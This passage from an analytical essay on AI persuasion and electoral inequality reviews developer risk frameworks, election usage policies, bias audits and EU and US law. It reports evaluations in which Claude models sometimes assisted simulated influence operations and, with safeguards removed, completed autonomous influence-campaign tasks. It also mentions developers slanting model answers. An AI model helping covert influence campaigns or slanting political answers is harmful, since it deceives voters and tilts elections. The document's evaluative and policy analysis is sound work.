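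Identity checks would favour groups with many real supporters and groups rich enough to pay real people to post. The checks would hurt dissidents who need anonymity. They would also add to the platforms' already large advantage by giving them more information about their users.

### Withholding persuasive models and transcripts

Researchers who study persuasion produce the data someone would need to train a persuasive model. AISI doesn't allow its researchers to share transcripts with third parties, partly for this reason and partly because transcripts often contain personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and the measurements they computed from the rest.

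This is a sensible precaution, but it may do more to stop small organisations than large ones. A government or a presidential campaign could easily afford to collect similar data, but a small charity couldn't. AI developers already hold far more conversations than any research institute, although they usually don't know how much each one changed the user's mind. Secrecy also makes defence harder, because independent researchers can't examine the full transcripts to find the techniques that worked.

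### What the developers have promised

In its first safety framework, published in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. It removed persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

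Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's reasoning unconvincing and argued that it assumes the harms of AI persuasion will stay ordinary and reversible. The last criterion fits inequality of influence badly, because a slow increase in one group's power is not instantaneous and can be remedied for a long time. By the time it became irremediable, a safety test would be of little use.

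Persuasion has since returned to OpenAI's risk frameworks in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with European and Californian law, lists "harmful manipulation" among four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of increasing danger for the other three (cyber offence, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation, where it calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". The company thinks that monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing models beforehand. Monitoring is better at catching a troll farm, since the same model can serve honest and dishonest campaigns, but it's much less likely to reveal a slant that OpenAI itself introduced.

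OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to develop the framework further, for reasons related to hacking, alignment and monitoring. Its *Path to Astra*, from September, still cites the April 2025 version.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how the company might test for this. But a model that gives every well-funded campaign a modest advantage would fall below the threshold.

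Anthropic has loosened its rules on campaigning step by step. An early version of its policy barred people from using its models to promote any candidate, party, issue or position, which would have ruled out both the campaign and the charity. In September 2025 Anthropic replaced this with narrower bans on deception, disruption of elections, and voter targeting, because users had complained that the old rule got in the way of research and political writing. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the latest version drops the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". That version took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms, so the ban still applied during the midterm campaign.

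The same revision tightened the rules on deception. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A new section bans all such activity, whether political or commercial, along with networks of websites built to influence search results and chatbot answers. The rules now depend on whether a message deceives people rather than whom it targets. This fits the evidence fairly well, since personal data has added little to AI's persuasiveness, but it also removes one restriction on organisations with large voter files.

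Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of how well such rules hold. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of 600 requests about elections, half of them harmful. In longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations, it responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 per cent of the time. Even a 6 per cent failure rate matters, because a determined operator can try again after a refusal. With the safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each completed more than half the tasks in a test of running an influence campaign without human prompting.

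Requests that violate election rules seem rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports them in about 0.002 per cent of conversations, or about five in a sample of 250,000, though this counts only the violations the company recognised.

Other companies' rules vary a lot. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that OpenAI's election statement forbids "scaled campaign messaging" and seems to allow other campaign work, while its formal policy forbids political campaigning altogether. OpenAI also refused political advertisements for the midterms. xAI had no clear election policy. A campaign that one company turns away can therefore go to another or run an open-weight model. This is easiest for campaigns with technical staff, so a strict rule at one company may mostly stop people like a school board candidate who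 only knows how to use ChatGPT.

### Published instructions and outside audits

Labels and speed limits don't stop a developer from slanting its model's answers. To catch that, outsiders need to see how the model behaves. Published system prompts helped them work out what had gone wrong with Grok, but a prompt doesn't show what a model learned in training.

Audits test a model's answers directly. Before releasing a Claude model, Anthropic measures whether it treats prompts from across the political spectrum with equal depth and care. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other would score badly. Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 per cent. Anthropic graded its own models, but it has published the method and the test questions, so anyone can repeat the test or run it on a competitor's model. It has also asked three outside organisations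 to review how its models handle political conversations.

Someone still has to decide what counts as bias. Both OpenAI and Anthropic mark a model down for refusing to discuss certain political topics. Bernard doubts that a refusal shows political bias unless one already sees the matter as one of free speech and censorship. A model that refused to discuss foreign aid with anyone would favour neither side's arguments, though it might help whichever side was already winning.

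Auditors should probably focus most on obscure contests. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who used Claude during the midterms wanted information, but that they were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in judicial races and ballot measures. An audit limited to questions about presidents and abortion would miss the questions where a slant in the AI's answers could have the most effect.

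Auditing chatbots for slant only helps if someone acts on the findings. It is useful mainly because developers who expect an audit have more reason to avoid slant. Audits are also among the measures here least likely to weaken small groups such as charities, which lose nothing when a chatbot is neutral.

### The law in Europe

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". As in the European Parliament's 2023 wording, the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The technique must also aim to materially distort their behaviour, or have that effect, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A separate clause covers AI systems that exploit people's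 age, disability, or social or economic situation.

In the dispute over foreign aid, the ban leaves most AI persuasion legal because it targets manipulation. A rich campaign can widen its lead without deceiving anyone, for example by using a chatbot that overwhelms voters with true facts. A chatbot that poses as a worried neighbour does deceive voters, but a prosecutor would still have to show that it impaired their judgement and that a changed opinion about the aid budget amounts to significant harm.

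The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The experiments on labels suggest that it will inform people but won't protect them much.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, which took effect in August 2025 and have been enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers must assess, and defines it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. One practical result so far is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written in response to the Code and includes a risk category with no tiers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that the Act deals mostly with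 specific uses and harm to individuals, and offers little help in judging how millions of harmless-looking messages together affect institutions.

The EU's less famous law on political advertising may have had a bigger effect on inequality. Since October 2025, it has required sponsors to be identified and restricted the use of personal data to target voters. Meta and Google responded by refusing all political advertisements in the EU, so Hungary's ruling party lost a channel it had dominated. Small challengers lost it too, but they had been using it much less.

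### The law in the United States

American rules concentrate on faked voices and images. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, AI-generated calls imitating President Biden in January 2024 urged an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to "save their vote" for November. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under an existing law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling doesn't cover chatbots that text voters.

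The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules for AI. It said the existing ban on fraudulently posing as a candidate or party applies whatever technology someone uses. Many states have laws against deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of candidates, but like the federal ban, these laws don't restrict written arguments.

California's bot law comes closest to regulating AI persuasion. Since 2019, it has banned using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot, so the law has the same limits as any labeling requirement.

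### Wider access

Most of these measures restrain somebody. The alternative is to help those with less influence, and there is some evidence that this works. AI seems to have helped people with weaker English get relief from their banks. Free or discounted models for charities would be easy to provide, but they would improve a charity's skill more than its reach.

Britain equalises political parties' reach on television and radio by banning paid political advertising and giving the larger parties free broadcasts. A similar rule for chatbots could require any assistant that accepts political sponsors to offer qualifying rivals the same space without charge. Nobody has tried this, and someone would have to decide which rivals qualify. Britain's free broadcasts go mainly to parties that already have support, so they help the second-largest party more than a new one.

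### Objections to regulating persuasion

Politics consists mostly of persuasion, and many of the measures above would restrict lawful speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI content about elections because it probably violated the First Amendment. Limiting honest arguments because they are too persuasive would be much harder to defend than limiting deception, and it would also restrict what voters may hear. This objection is weaker against disclosure rules and barely applies to audits, which leave everyone free to say what they like.

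Another difficulty is that covert operators don't label their messages, show their instructions or apply for verified accounts, so strict rules could weaken honest groups and leave dishonest ones untouched, as in the third row of the table above. Rules can still make covert operations harder by giving platforms and developers grounds to remove the operators. Rules also restrain the rich, visible campaigns that must obey them, and these are the actors most likely to be ahead. The objection applies most to measures that depend on the persuader's cooperation.

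Controls on persuasion give power to whoever writes and enforces them. A government could restrict its opponents' AI in the name of safety while exempting its own public information campaigns, giving it the one-sided advantage that makes lock-in most likely in Kunievsky's model. Companies have similar power with fewer checks. Anthropic's previous policy allowed it to cut off a customer if it learned of a violation. Rijo reports that the new policy requires only that Anthropic "suspect that you may have violated" it, although it also adds milder responses such as a warning. A campaign that lost access two weeks before an election would have had no court hearing and would have little time to contest the decision.

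Rules are easiest to abuse when they leave much to the judgement of officials or employees, such as what is misleading or which views are extreme. A requirement that every political chatbot show its instructions and name its sponsor is much harder to abuse, because a governing party has to meet it like everyone else.
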